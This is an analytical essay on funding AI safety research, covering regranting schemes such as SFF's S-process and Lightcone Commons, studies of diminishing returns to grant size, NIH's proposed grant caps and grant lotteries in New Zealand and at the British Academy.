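The FTX Future Fund, which ran a regranting programme in 2022, is the obvious place to look for results. On 23 November 2026 Young (2026), an evaluator for a similar scheme called Lightcone Commons, asked LessWrong's readers in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* which grants had done the most harm and what Lightcone Commons could do better. Young left aside the fraud at FTX and suspected that "freewheeling regranting" was back. Young would probably not have needed to ask a forum if a good evaluation of the 2022 grants were readily available.

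### Fast grants, and funds for small donors

BlueDot Impact aims to make grants quickly. Its Rapid Grants, worth up to $20,000, take about 15 minutes to apply for, and applicants hear back in five days on average. People who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full time can apply for a career grant of up to $200,000, with an average wait of 12 days. New projects can ask for $20,000 to $200,000 in seed money and an introduction to larger funders. BlueDot made nearly all of its grants in 2026, about four a day.

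BlueDot has around 20 staff, most of whom have other jobs to do, so nobody there can examine each application for long. That may be sensible for grants this small. If a grantmaker's time costs $100 an hour, ten hours of checking costs $1,000, which is 14% of an average BlueDot grant and 0.1% of a $1 million one. But BlueDot is a single organisation with its own standards, so it adds many small grants to the field without adding many judges. Its running total counts grants and dollars. Learning how many recipients stayed in the field because of the money would require following up with them and, ideally, with people BlueDot narrowly turned down.

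The Long-Term Future Fund used to make many small grants like these. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who managed it, reported that it paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, averaging about $37,000. They accepted 37% of applications, with a median response time of 29 days. Both figures look generous compared with current open calls. The fund then shrank from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million across 20 grants in 2025, before EA Funds, the effective altruist body that ran it, closed it. The outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. This is a bad sign for small patrons who work inside a larger charity, since individuals are the people they hope to reach.

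The fund's managers sent most of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, to existing applicants and related projects, largely through Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million more went to starting its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has one full-time grantmaker, Lowe Lundin. The new fund's grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000. It tells applicants to expect a reply in six to eight weeks, but warns that replies are currently slower. By 1 November, nearly three months after its launch, it had not published any grants.

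Small donors have also been able to give through Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, about $690 each. Longview's staff chose the recipients. They could keep money ready for an urgent request and act within days, which a crowd of small donors can't do. The fund also saved donors time, since an hour each spent picking a charity would have added up to more than a year of full-time work. Longview is now closing the fund.

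A donor lottery lets small donors keep the decision among themselves. Each donor pays into a pot, and the organiser draws one donor at random, with chances proportional to their contributions. The winner decides where the whole pot goes. Suppose 20 people contribute $5,000 each. Each has a 5% chance of directing $100,000, so each directs $5,000 on average, the same as by giving alone. But only the winner has to do any research. If a good choice takes 40 hours, the group spends 40 hours instead of 800, and the winner can easily justify spending 100 hours.

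A donor lottery works as long as the hundred-thousandth dollar does about as much good as the first. It also assumes that the donors have no special knowledge. Someone who already knows an excellent researcher in need of $5,000 should give the money to that researcher instead of entering a lottery. Regranting suits people with this kind of local knowledge better than a lottery does. Effective altruist donors have held several lotteries, but none of the thirteen funders on Manifund's list is a lottery.

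### How the S-process divides the money

Independent patrons may all like a project but each wait for the others to fund it, a problem that one big foundation doesn't have. If others pay, a donor can save their own money for causes that only they care about. Investors, by contrast, want to get into a good company early because early money buys a larger stake.

The S-process, short for "simulation process", is an attempt to solve this. Evaluators rate the marginal value of funding a project, which is the value of giving it one more dollar. This rating usually falls as the grant grows. For example, the first $50,000 may pay for the only researcher and the tenth $50,000 for a better office.

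Suppose an evaluator has $160,000 to allocate. The evaluator rates the first dollar to project Alpha at 10, and the rating falls steadily to 0 at $200,000. Project Beta's rating starts at 6 and falls steadily to 0 at $120,000. The software gives each dollar to whichever project has the higher rating at that point. Alpha gets the first $80,000, which lowers its rating to 6, the same as Beta's. The two projects then split the remaining $80,000 equally, so Alpha ends with $120,000 and Beta with $40,000, and one more dollar to either would be rated 4. If a panel had ranked the two projects and funded only the winner, Alpha would have received all $160,000, and the last dollar would have been rated about 2.

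Lightcone Commons asks for the same thing in the form of a funding order. The evaluator writes, in effect, "fund Alpha until Beta is as good, then both until Gamma is as good", and so on until the money runs out. Either way, the software can work out how the evaluator would divide any sum, so nobody needs to know the budget in advance.

The software lets evaluators take turns allocating money. On each turn, the money goes to the project that evaluator rates highest given what the others have already contributed, so an evaluator whose favourite has enough funds the next project on their list. A project that one evaluator loves and five consider useless can therefore get a decent grant, even though averaging the six scores might have ruled it out. SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and warns readers that its lists do not represent the group's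 average opinion. The evaluators also discuss their ratings with each other. In 2023 they voted on which disagreements to discuss, then revised their ratings before the software's final run.

Funders rate evaluators in much the same way as evaluators rate projects. A funder who trusts Alice most might let her allocate money until her next recommendation is only as good as Bob's first, because the more money she has, the further down her list she must go. Funders can also rank projects themselves, bring their own evaluators or overrule the result. Habryka estimates that a round can take two or three hours for a funder who brings a trusted evaluator, about 10 for one who has to learn which of the platform's evaluators to trust, and about 50 for one who chooses projects directly.

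Finally, when several funders want to pay for the same thing, the software splits the cost among them in proportion to the total each is giving away. Suppose A has $2 million to give and wants to fund a project up to $100,000, while B has $1 million and wants to fund it up to $150,000.

| Part of the grant | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000, which both want | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| Next $50,000, which only B wants | $0 | $50,000 |
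| Total | $66,667 | $83,333 |

The project gets $150,000, the higher of the two limits, and B pays more than A despite having half the money. If a third funder, C, joins with $1 million and a limit of $50,000, the three split the first $50,000 in the ratio 2:1:1. The project still gets $150,000, but A now pays $58,333 and B pays $79,167, and both can spend the savings on projects lower on their lists.

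Andreas Stuhlmüller planned to put about $100,000 into Lightcone Commons' first round, and Tallinn planned to put in $10 million. Under the rule, if they were the only two who wanted a project, and wanted it equally, Stuhlmüller would pay about 1% of the cost. A small patron's money therefore goes mostly to projects that the large patrons missed or rated lower. If small patrons know things that large ones don't, their money should go to these projects.

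But the rule depends on funders being honest about their preferences. In the table's example, A could leave the project out and let B pay the full $150,000, which would free $66,667 for A's other favourites. Lightcone Commons deals with this by letting the other funders revise their budgets and orders whenever one funder changes theirs. The round closes only when all of them approve, though no funder can block another's grant. If the revisions continue without agreement, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder. Anyone who agrees to a final allocation and then fails to pay within two months can never take part again.

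Larger patrons also use these schemes to draw in other donors. Tallinn made the $10 million for Lightcone Commons conditional on $10 million from elsewhere. Since 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has made some grants as pledges to match outside donations, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. At a rate of two to one, a group that raises $50,000 from its own supporters gets $100,000 from SFF.

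### What the pooled rounds have funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended 115 grants in its 2026 main round, averaging about $549,000 each. Its evaluators worked in three tracks, one general and two with a special interest in freedom or fairness, and the money was distributed differently than the fund had expected. The estimates below come from SFF's announcement of the round, and the results come from Manifund.

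| Track | Evaluators | Estimate beforehand | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10M–$20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom | 3 | $2M–$4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2M–$4M | $8.02M |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | — | — | $10.40M |
| **Total** | **12** | **$14M–$28M** | **$63.13M** |

The Freedom track's three evaluators steered about half the money, nearly eight times the top of their estimated range. Because the funders decide how far to trust each evaluator, a round with twelve of them can end up relying heavily on three. Judging by its name, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender" is an artificial evaluator that averages the human evaluators' judgments. If so, about a sixth of the money followed the average opinion, which the S-process is otherwise meant to avoid.

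The round was also slow. Applications closed on 22 April and the recommendations came out more than five months later, on 30 September. The head of the company that runs the round admitted to confusion and delays. Speculation Grants help applicants through the wait if a Speculator chooses to support them.

SFF's announcements list recipients and sums but not what the funded projects achieved. The fund is unusually well placed to find out, because it has organised about $216 million of gifts and grants since 2019 and its software collects each evaluator's ratings. It could use its own records to check whether projects with a single champion did better or worse than projects that most evaluators quite liked, which would directly test the belief that committees throw away good ideas.

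At the launch of Lightcone Commons, Habryka expected a first round of $15 million to $25 million, but by 1 November the platform estimated about $45 million. It had settled the grants by mid-November. Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, announced that the platform's funders had together granted it $275,000. Fifteen evaluators had signed up, including Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group. Both had also evaluated for SFF in 2025, so the two pooled schemes share some judges as well as their two best-known patrons. The second round closes in mid-December. Habryka hopes to hold a round every month in early 2027, which would cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks.

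## Whether larger grants buy more research per dollar

Evaluators in the S-process guess how quickly the value of extra dollars to a project falls. Scholars of public science funding have tried to measure the same thing, mostly by comparing scientists' publications with their funding. If returns diminish steeply, a funder can get more research by splitting the same budget into smaller grants.

### A simple model of returns

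A common way to describe the relationship is a power law:

I = aF^b

F is the money a recipient gets and I is the impact of their work, measured, for example, in papers or citations. The constant a reflects how productive the recipient is, and b sets how impact grows with money. If b is 1, twice the money brings twice the impact. If b is above 1, it brings more than twice, perhaps because a large group generates ideas that a small one would not. If b is between 0 and 1, it brings less than twice.

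Suppose research output is proportional to grant size raised to the power b. If b = 0.57, two half-size grants to equally productive people together yield 2 × 0.5^0.57, or about 1.35 times as much as one full-size grant. Splitting a grant into k equal parts multiplies the total by k^(1−b), so ten parts would yield about 2.7 times as much. If b = 1.14, two halves would yield only about 0.91 times as much as the whole.

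With b = 0.57, splitting a budget evenly between two researchers produces more than giving it all to the better one, as long as the other is at least 48% as productive. But a funder who knew that one was twice as productive as the other would get the most from the budget by giving that person about five times as much money. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to spread money out, but not to give everyone the same amount.

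The model is also implausible for very small grants. Its formula implies that splitting one large grant into a thousand would yield almost 20 times as much research, but nobody can do much research with a thousandth of a grant. The power law can only be trusted within the range of observed grant sizes.

### Two Canadian studies

In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Fortin and Currie fitted this model to 374 Canadian university researchers who won grants from the country's natural sciences council in 2002. They compared each researcher's total funding from the council over four years with four measures of what the researcher published from 2003 to 2006. The table gives their estimates of b, with an asterisk marking those that are reliably below 1.

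| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 0.40* | 0.84 | 0.39* |
| Citations to those papers | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the most-cited paper | 0.57* | 0.79 | 0.58* |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22* | 0.22* | 0.43* |

No estimate of b is reliably above 1, so the data don't support the idea that large grants pay off more than proportionally. The evidence that they pay off less is good but not uniform, because five of the twelve estimates are also compatible with constant returns. When Fortin and Currie left out the people with the smallest grants, b for the number of papers rose to 0.98 in animal biology and 1.12 in chemistry. They wrote that spreading the money still came out ahead, but with b that close to 1, spreading it makes almost no difference to the number of papers.

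Differences in funding also explained only 3% to 28% of the variation in impact between researchers, depending on the discipline and the measure. Two people with equal grants often did very differently, which gives a funder a second reason to spread money. Fortin and Currie calculated that the best paper of a researcher with double the average funding would attract 58% more citations than the best paper of one researcher with average funding. But it would attract 14% fewer than the best paper from a random pair of researchers with average funding, because the funder then has two chances of backing someone who does unusually well. Two small grants also produced 20% more very highly cited papers than one large one.

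The people compared here differ in many ways besides funding. If the council gave its largest grants to the ablest scientists, part of the apparent return to money is a return to talent, and the true b is lower than the table suggests. If the largest grants went to people whose research was more expensive, the true b is higher. The council instructed reviewers in its manual to expect normal costs in most applications, so the second problem is probably smaller.

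Fortin and Currie also compared the same researchers over time. Those whose funding rose in the following four years did not, on average, publish more than before, and the best predictor of a researcher's later output was their earlier output. This comparison controls for fixed differences in talent, but it is noisy, and some of the benefit of a larger grant may take more than four years to appear.

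Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) used far more data in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, which covered 12,720 researchers in Québec, their grants from 1998 to 2012 and their publications from 2000 to 2013. They split each grant equally among its applicants, then added up each person's funding across more than 900 funding bodies. Their estimates of b ranged from 0.08 to 0.32, which would make large grants look very wasteful.

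Those figures are not robust, because they rose sharply when Mongeon and colleagues removed the data points with the most influence on the fitted line. In natural sciences and engineering, b rose from 0.32 to 0.92 for the number of papers and from 0.24 to 1.22 for papers among the 10% most cited. One likely reason is that a fifth of the researchers had no grants, and a formula based on logarithms handles zeros badly.

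But the removed points included the 20 best-funded people in each field, who matter most for judging very large sums. In health research, those 20 received on average 27 times as much money as everyone else and published about 6 times as many papers. The figures were 40 times and 5 times in natural sciences and engineering, and 32 times and 19 times in social sciences. Putting each pair into the power law gives a b of roughly 0.54, 0.44 and 0.85. These estimates are crude, but they are consistent with Fortin and Currie's and don't depend on how the zeros are treated.

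Smoothed curves through Mongeon and colleagues' data suggested that gains slow at about C$50,000 a year per researcher. In natural sciences and engineering, the curves kept rising more slowly until about C$300,000 and then fell. Mongeon and colleagues warned that they could not infer any causal mechanism. They found that many of the best-funded people were deans and heads of department, who may lend their names to applications while their colleagues do the research.

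### Nineteen studies of grant size

The Canadian results are typical. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews 92 papers on the question. Many were opinion pieces, but 19 compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of them, larger grants brought no detectable gain, worse results, or gains that tapered off above some size. In the other two, larger grants were associated with better results, but neither study tested whether the gains tapered off.

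The 17 studies disagree more than the count suggests. One covered 227 biology projects at nine levels of funding and found no significant difference in total citations between the levels, which would put b close to zero. Another compared ordinary grants from an American heart and lung institute, with a median of $1.87 million, with grants from the 2009 stimulus package, with a median of $1.03 million. Both groups received about the same number of citations per million dollars, as b = 1 predicts. A funder relying on the first study would cut grants drastically, but the second gives no reason to change anything.

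The size at which gains taper off also varies widely. Jeremy Berg, who ran the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, found that laboratories produced only slightly more once they had more than about $250,000 to $300,000, and produced less above about $750,000. For mental health grants, the slowdown came at about $4.5 million. Part of the gap arises because Berg's figures are for a laboratory, while the mental health figure is for a whole grant, which usually lasts several years.

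Some of the more careful comparisons are the least favorable to large grants. South Africa's national research foundation gave generous funding to holders of prestigious research chairs, and each additional paper from a chair-holder cost 22 times as much as one from a similar scientist without a chair. However, 10 of the 24 studies of money and performance that Aagaard and colleagues found relied on simple correlations. More than half of all the literature they reviewed was about the United States and Canada, with a heavy emphasis on biomedicine.

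### When a grant is too small

Aagaard and colleagues concluded that grants can be too small as well as too large. The usual argument for larger grants is that a group needs a critical mass of people, equipment and expertise before it can attempt certain projects. Large, stable grants may also help a group recruit good people and spare a funder the work of reviewing many small applications. The reviewers thought that the critical mass may not be very high, and several studies they cited found that groups of around five to eight people were the most productive.

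The power law can accommodate this with one change. Suppose every recipient has to spend a fixed sum c before any research happens, on things such as accounts, legal advice and a minimum of equipment. Impact then becomes I = a(F − c)^b. Dividing by F to get impact per dollar and finding the maximum gives a best grant size of

F = c / (1 − b)

The best grant is about 2.3 times the fixed cost when b = 0.57 and ten times when b = 0.9. So a funder who accepts that returns diminish may still want large grants if startup costs are high or returns diminish slowly. The fixed cost matters as much as b, but the studies above were mostly attempts to estimate b.

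Large grants could also change what people choose to work on. Biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, get larger and longer grants with fewer conditions than government-funded scientists do. Azoulay and colleagues found in 2011 that the Institute's scientists produced more papers with very high impact and more with very low impact, and changed direction more often, as one would expect of people taking risks. But the grants differed in size, length and freedom all at once, so nobody can say which was responsible.

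In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed 4,175 American professors to try to separate the effect of a grant's size from that of its length. They offered each professor a hypothetical grant, randomly varying the size from $100,000 to $2 million and the length from 2 to 10 years, and asked for the two most important changes it would let them make. Professors offered larger grants more often chose to expand existing projects and less often chose to start work in new directions.

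The effects were small. Myers and Tham estimate that going from the smallest grant to the largest made professors about 8 percentage points more likely to choose expansion, which 61% chose overall, and about 5 points less likely to choose a new direction, which 33% chose. The second shift was not statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of effects they had tested. Larger grants also seemed to make professors a little more willing to take risks, but that effect was not significant after the adjustment either. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among professors with tenure, whose jobs are safer if a project fails.

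The survey measured intentions, and only 3% of the people contacted completed it. It randomized which grant each person was offered, so talent can't explain the differences in their answers. The results don't fit the belief that large grants free scientists to explore, but they don't show that small grants transform anyone's research. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, the average professor would have given up only about $57,000 of a $782,000 grant to have one more year to spend it, so researchers with grants of that size seem to want money more than time.

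### What happens when money suddenly becomes easier to get

Few studies of real grants come close to an experiment. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) describes one from Argentina, in which grant winners went on to publish more papers than high-scoring applicants who were turned down. It also mentions research in Luxembourg in which the gains from national grants vanished after five years. But both compared having a grant with not having one, so they don't show whether one grant of $1 million produces more research than ten of $100,000.

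Around the turn of the century, the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, compared scientists who won their first major NIH grant before the increase with those who won it towards the end, and matched each group with similar scientists who had not yet won one. The sample included 14,547 scientists in all.

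Scientists who won grants when money was plentiful published 14% fewer papers over the next five years than the scientists they were matched with, and got 16% fewer citations. Their work was also 9% less novel, as judged by how often it combined topics that nobody had combined before. The average grant had risen by about $40,000 a year, or 16%, and adjusting for each project's budget widened the gap in papers to 20%. The gap was largest among the ablest scientists. Lerchenmueller attributes this to people choosing safer projects when they no longer had to be outstanding to get funded.

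The result mainly concerns the total amount of money in a field and only partly the size of each grant. The comparison group may also have gained from the boom, for instance through jobs in richer laboratories, which would shrink the apparent benefit of winning a grant. If the explanation is right, though, it should worry people in any field whose funding is growing quickly, whether the grants are large or small.

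### The fight over a cap at NIH

NIH has twice tried to act on the evidence. Its own analyses showed that papers and citations did not rise in proportion to the number of grants a laboratory held. In early 2017 its leaders announced the Grant Support Index, which would assign points to each type of grant and limit each researcher to the equivalent of three standard NIH research grants. NIH estimated that the limit would affect about 3% of researchers and free enough money for about 900 new grants.

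Famous scientists and their universities were furious about NIH's plan to limit grants per researcher. According to Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?*, one Harvard researcher compared it to benching a star quarterback, telling the *Boston Globe* that "you want Tom Brady on the field every time". NIH dropped the plan within about a month.

The power law can be used to test the Brady argument. Suppose that b is 0.57 and a star holds four equal grants. Taking one away lowers the star's output by about a third of what the star would produce with only one grant. A newcomer with no other grant could therefore use the money equally well while being about a third as productive as the star. If b is 0.9, the newcomer has to be about 79% as productive. The argument therefore depends on how much more productive the stars are and how fast their returns fall,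 and both sides of the 2017 quarrel could have been right about different laboratories.

NIH tried again in June 2026 with a simpler rule. In its *Request for Information* (2026), it proposed capping the number of research project grants one person can lead at once, and asked whether the cap should be two, three or four. Its reasons included diminishing returns, support for younger scientists, and the difficulty of supervising a very large team. Anyone over the cap would have to give up a grant, or hand it to another researcher, when they renewed a grant or won a new one.

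| Cap on grants per researcher | Researchers over the cap in fiscal 2025 | Money freed | Extra grants for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2% | $1.28 billion | 1,900 |
| 3 | 3.6% | $2.04 billion | 3,020 |
| 2 | 10.7% | $3.53 billion | 5,230 |

The Good Science Project, which campaigns for reform of science funding, agreed with all of NIH's aims but disliked its method. It pointed out that the studies NIH relied on showed correlation, not causation. It also objected that they counted papers and citations, when the public wants discoveries and progress against diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. It argued that rewarding whatever is easiest to count distorts science. NIH had also cited research in which small teams did more innovative work than large ones. The group accepted that this may be true on average, but noted that Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin was of little use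 until others had spent years on clinical trials and mass production.

The group suggested two alternatives to a cap, which were adding $2 billion to $3 billion for newer scientists or limiting how many grants a person may lead in a lifetime. It also proposed an experiment that would randomly assign proposals to two tracks, favour people with few or no grants in one track, and compare the results years later.

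The first objection, that the studies show only correlation, is weaker than it seems. If grant reviewers favour abler scientists, the correlation makes large grants look better than they are, yet they still do badly in most of the studies. The objection to counting papers is harder to answer. A laboratory that spends $3 million on one long trial may publish less than ten laboratories that each produce a string of small findings, but its work may matter more.

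Nearly 3,300 people and organisations commented on the proposal. According to NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026), 40% opposed it, 27% supported it and 32% had mixed views. Anyone could respond, so the percentages don't show what scientists in general think. About half of the supporters wanted a cap of two. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, backed a cap with safeguards, according to its own report, *FASEB Supports NIH Research Project Grant Cap with Key Safeguards* (Cobb, 2026).

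About 750 responses asked NIH to cap dollars instead of grants, and the research supports this, because Mongeon and Berg measured how much money a person or laboratory had. Under a cap of two grants, someone with two very large grants could keep both, while someone with three small ones would have to give one up. People might apply for fewer, bigger grants, or put a junior colleague's name on a grant they still controlled. NIH said in August that it was considering the comments, and it has not yet announced a decision.

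### Applying this to AI safety

This evidence is about how much money each recipient gets, not how many funders there are. NIH, a single funder, could make 5,230 extra grants without any new patron, just as Coefficient Giving already pays for small grants through BlueDot Impact. If Fortin and Currie are right, that is a reason to make grants smaller, but it doesn't yet show that more foundations are needed.

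Even the numbers on grant size do not carry over directly to AI safety. The Canadian researchers had university jobs. Their grants paid for students, supplies and fieldwork, and a separate body paid for major equipment. A self-employed AI safety researcher has to pay for rent and food from the grant, which makes the fixed cost c much larger. If that person needs $80,000 a year to live on, and b is 0.57, the best grant is about $186,000 a year. The C$50,000 at which gains slowed in Québec would not cover those living costs. Small top-ups to people who already have a salary, such as PhD students and professors, are much closer to what the Canadian studies measured.

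Salaries and computing power cost more in AI research than in most of biology, but higher prices alone only raise the threshold above which there is just as strong a case for splitting the money. If everything costs three times as much, a threshold of $750,000 becomes $2.25 million. The case for large grants would be stronger if a group had to pay a large one-time cost, such as building the software to run experiments on big models, or if an experiment could not be done with a tenth of the computing power.

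Many of the largest AI safety grants also go to organisations, while most of these studies follow individual researchers or laboratories. One explanation for diminishing returns is that a professor with a huge laboratory becomes a manager, with little time left to do research or train anyone. An organisation can delay that problem by hiring a second research lead, but it can't avoid it forever, since the studies that counted people instead of dollars also found that returns fell as projects added participants. Still, a $20 million grant to a group with ten good leads may suffer less from diminishing returns than a $3 million grant to a professor who supervises everyone alone.

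The greatest difficulty is that AI safety has no agreed measure of output. Counting papers and citations would miss a test that persuades a company to delay a model, or advice that ends up in a law. If most of the value comes from a few successes, the closest measure in the Canadian data is citations to the most-cited paper, where b was between 0.57 and 0.79. That favours spreading the money, as long as small projects can produce the same kind of success.

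Resolution's $160 million grant shows why this proviso matters. Suppose the grant has a 20% chance of producing a method that makes advanced AI much safer. If a funder divided the money into 160 grants of $1 million, each would need only about a 0.14% chance of producing such a method to match those odds. Small grants may be able to meet that bar, but if the method requires a large team working together with a great deal of computing power, each of them has no chance. Studies of Canadian biologists can't settle whether small grants could produce such a method.

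Funders could test whether larger grants buy more research per dollar when the grants are small. BlueDot, for example, could double the sum for a random half of the people it accepts for career grants, then ask experienced researchers a year or two later to rate everyone's work without knowing who got more. If the doubled grants did not lead to much better work, BlueDot could keep the smaller grants and fund nearly twice as many people for the same money. A funder that makes only a handful of $20 million grants a year could not run this test, because it would have too few recipients to separate the effect of the money from luck.

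## What grant lotteries show about funders' ability to pick projects

The case for letting a few large funders direct most of the money depends on their specialists being able to tell which projects will succeed. If their guesses are little better than chance, the field loses little by spreading decisions among part-time evaluators, or even choosing projects by lottery. Several science funders have tried something close to a lottery, and their results give some idea of how much expert judgement is worth.

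Suppose a judge scores every application and funds those with the highest scores. Compared with funding the same number at random, the average funded project improves by

gain = r × i × σ

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and how well the projects turn out, from 0 for blind guessing to 1 for perfect foresight. The standard deviation σ measures how much projects differ in value. The number i rises as the judge funds a smaller share of the projects. If the scores follow a bell curve, i is about 0.8 when the judge funds the best-scoring half and about 1.75 for the best tenth.

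If a few projects matter far more than the rest, σ might be twice the value of an average project. An r of 0.1 then makes the funded tenth 35% more valuable than a random tenth, and an r of 0.3 makes it about twice as valuable. Even weak judgement can therefore be worth paying for when projects differ a lot in value, as they probably do in AI safety. But the formula compares a judge with chance, so it doesn't show whether a large funder's staff judge better than scattered patrons would, which is what the two camps disagree about. Muehlhauser and Alexander's argument over whether Coefficient's specialists choose better than SFF's part-time evaluators was in effect about the difference between the two groups' r.

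### How well reviewers' scores predict results

NIH has the best data, because its panels of scientists give applications a percentile score and it mostly funds them in order of score. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, counted the papers and citations from 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have funded 58% of those that ended up in the more-cited half, compared with 50% if it had chosen by coin toss. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 334 produced no citations.

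Fang and colleagues accepted that reviewers can recognise seriously flawed applications. They suggested that panels could identify the top fifth and let NIH either pick the winners by lottery or choose them to suit its own priorities. In the same year, Fang and Casadevall (2016) made a fuller case for such a lottery in *Research Funding*, arguing that it would also reduce bias against women, minorities and younger scientists.

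The economists who had put the data together reached a more favourable conclusion in 2015. They used 137,215 grants, including those with weaker scores, and compared applicants with similar publication records, earlier grants and institutions. A score about 10 points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1%.

Both results can be true. In the economists' sample, the average grant drew 291 citations and the standard deviation was 574, so a score is a poor predictor of how any one grant will do. But the 1% figure corresponds to an r of about 0.09, and with a standard deviation twice the average, the formula implies that the better-scoring half would draw about 14% more citations than a random half. That gain is valuable to a funder with thousands of grants, even though it is useless for predicting how one laboratory will do.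 The true gain may be a little smaller, because citations became more common over the years while NIH became more selective.

Whether a gain of that size is worthwhile depends on how much time the judging takes. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, a blog essay about science funding, cites an estimate that peer review takes time worth 20% to 35% of the money it allocates, most of it applicants' time. The essay concludes that reviewers do substantially better than chance, especially for the most influential papers, but can't rank a "messy middle" of applications.

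Neither analysis of NIH's scores covers rejected applications. Scholars have tried to fill that gap by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, but those who missed may apply again only if their research is going well. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science…*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), describes how this can make rejected applicants look better than they were. A random draw avoids this problem because only luck separates the winners from the losers.

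### Ways of mixing chance and judgement

Funders have combined reviewers and lotteries in several ways. The table draws on two accounts, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) and *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram).

| Type | What chance decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-break | Which of several equally ranked applications gets the last of the money | Swiss National Science Foundation |
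| Threshold | Who wins among everyone who passes a quality check | Health Research Council of New Zealand, British Academy |
| Threshold with bypass | Who wins in the middle, after the best applications get money outright | Wellcome, University of Leeds |
| Lottery before review | Who may submit a full proposal | Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education |

Whether a funder lets the top applications bypass the draw reflects how far it trusts its reviewers. Davies and Ingram, who ran the Leeds scheme, quote a review for Britain's main public research funder which found that panels reliably recognise the very best and the unsuitable applications but choose arbitrarily in the upper middle. A bypass suits a funder who believes that, and it leaves few awards to chance. At Leeds, reviewers rejected 14 of 26 new applications, funded six outright and entered the other six in a draw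 for the one grant the university could still afford. Three of the 12 applicants who answered a survey said the element of chance had put them off, and none said it had attracted them.

### New Zealand's experiment, and how large it needed to be

In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand began awarding its Explorer Grants by lottery among shortlisted applications that had passed peer review. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of the researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as those who lost (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

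Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"*, strongly suspected that missing out on funding would hurt productivity and were waiting for New Zealand's results. Those results neither confirm nor rule this out, because the intervals are so wide that winning could have cut a researcher's papers by a third or raised them by more than a third. Philip Clarke, one of the study's researchers, told HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were "inconclusive" and that the study mattered as a proof of concept.

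The width of the interval shows how many people a better trial would need. The calculation uses logarithms, because the result is a ratio:

1. The logarithms of 0.67 and 1.39 are −0.40 and 0.33, so the interval is 0.73 wide. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, which makes the standard error 0.186.
2. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. The logarithm of 1.2, a 20% rise, is 0.182, so the standard error must be 0.065.
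3. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The trial therefore needs 88 × (0.186 / 0.065)², or about 720 researchers.

The same calculation for citations gives about 480. With 88 people, the New Zealand study could reliably have detected only a rise in papers of about 70% or more. Real effects may be far smaller. According to *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), an NIH grant of roughly $1.7 million led to one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. Detecting a 7% difference with data as noisy as New Zealand's would take about 5,200 researchers.

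The experiment also measured the effect of funding by comparing lottery winners and losers from the same shortlist, so it can't show whether the reviewers chose that shortlist well.

### The British Academy's small grants

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began a larger experiment in 2022. Its Fellows check whether applications for grants of up to £10,000 meet a quality threshold, and the Academy then funds a random selection of those that do. About 60% of applicants pass.

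So far the results concern who applies and who wins. In the trial's first two rounds the academy assessed 1,702 applications, 32% more than the year before, as it reported in the British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023). By 2025 a single round drew over 1,100 applications, compared with about 600 before the change. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) gives the shares by ethnic background:

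| Background | Applications before | Applications after | Awards before | Awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

The mix of recipients changed mainly because the mix of applicants did. Before the lottery, Asian researchers' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications, and it still is. Since the draw is random, any gap must come from the Fellows' quality check or from luck.

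The number of applicants might have risen anyway, so *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programmes that kept the old method. It estimates that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. The extra applicants are good for variety, but if the number of grants stays the same, each applicant's chance of winning falls and the Fellows have more applications to check.

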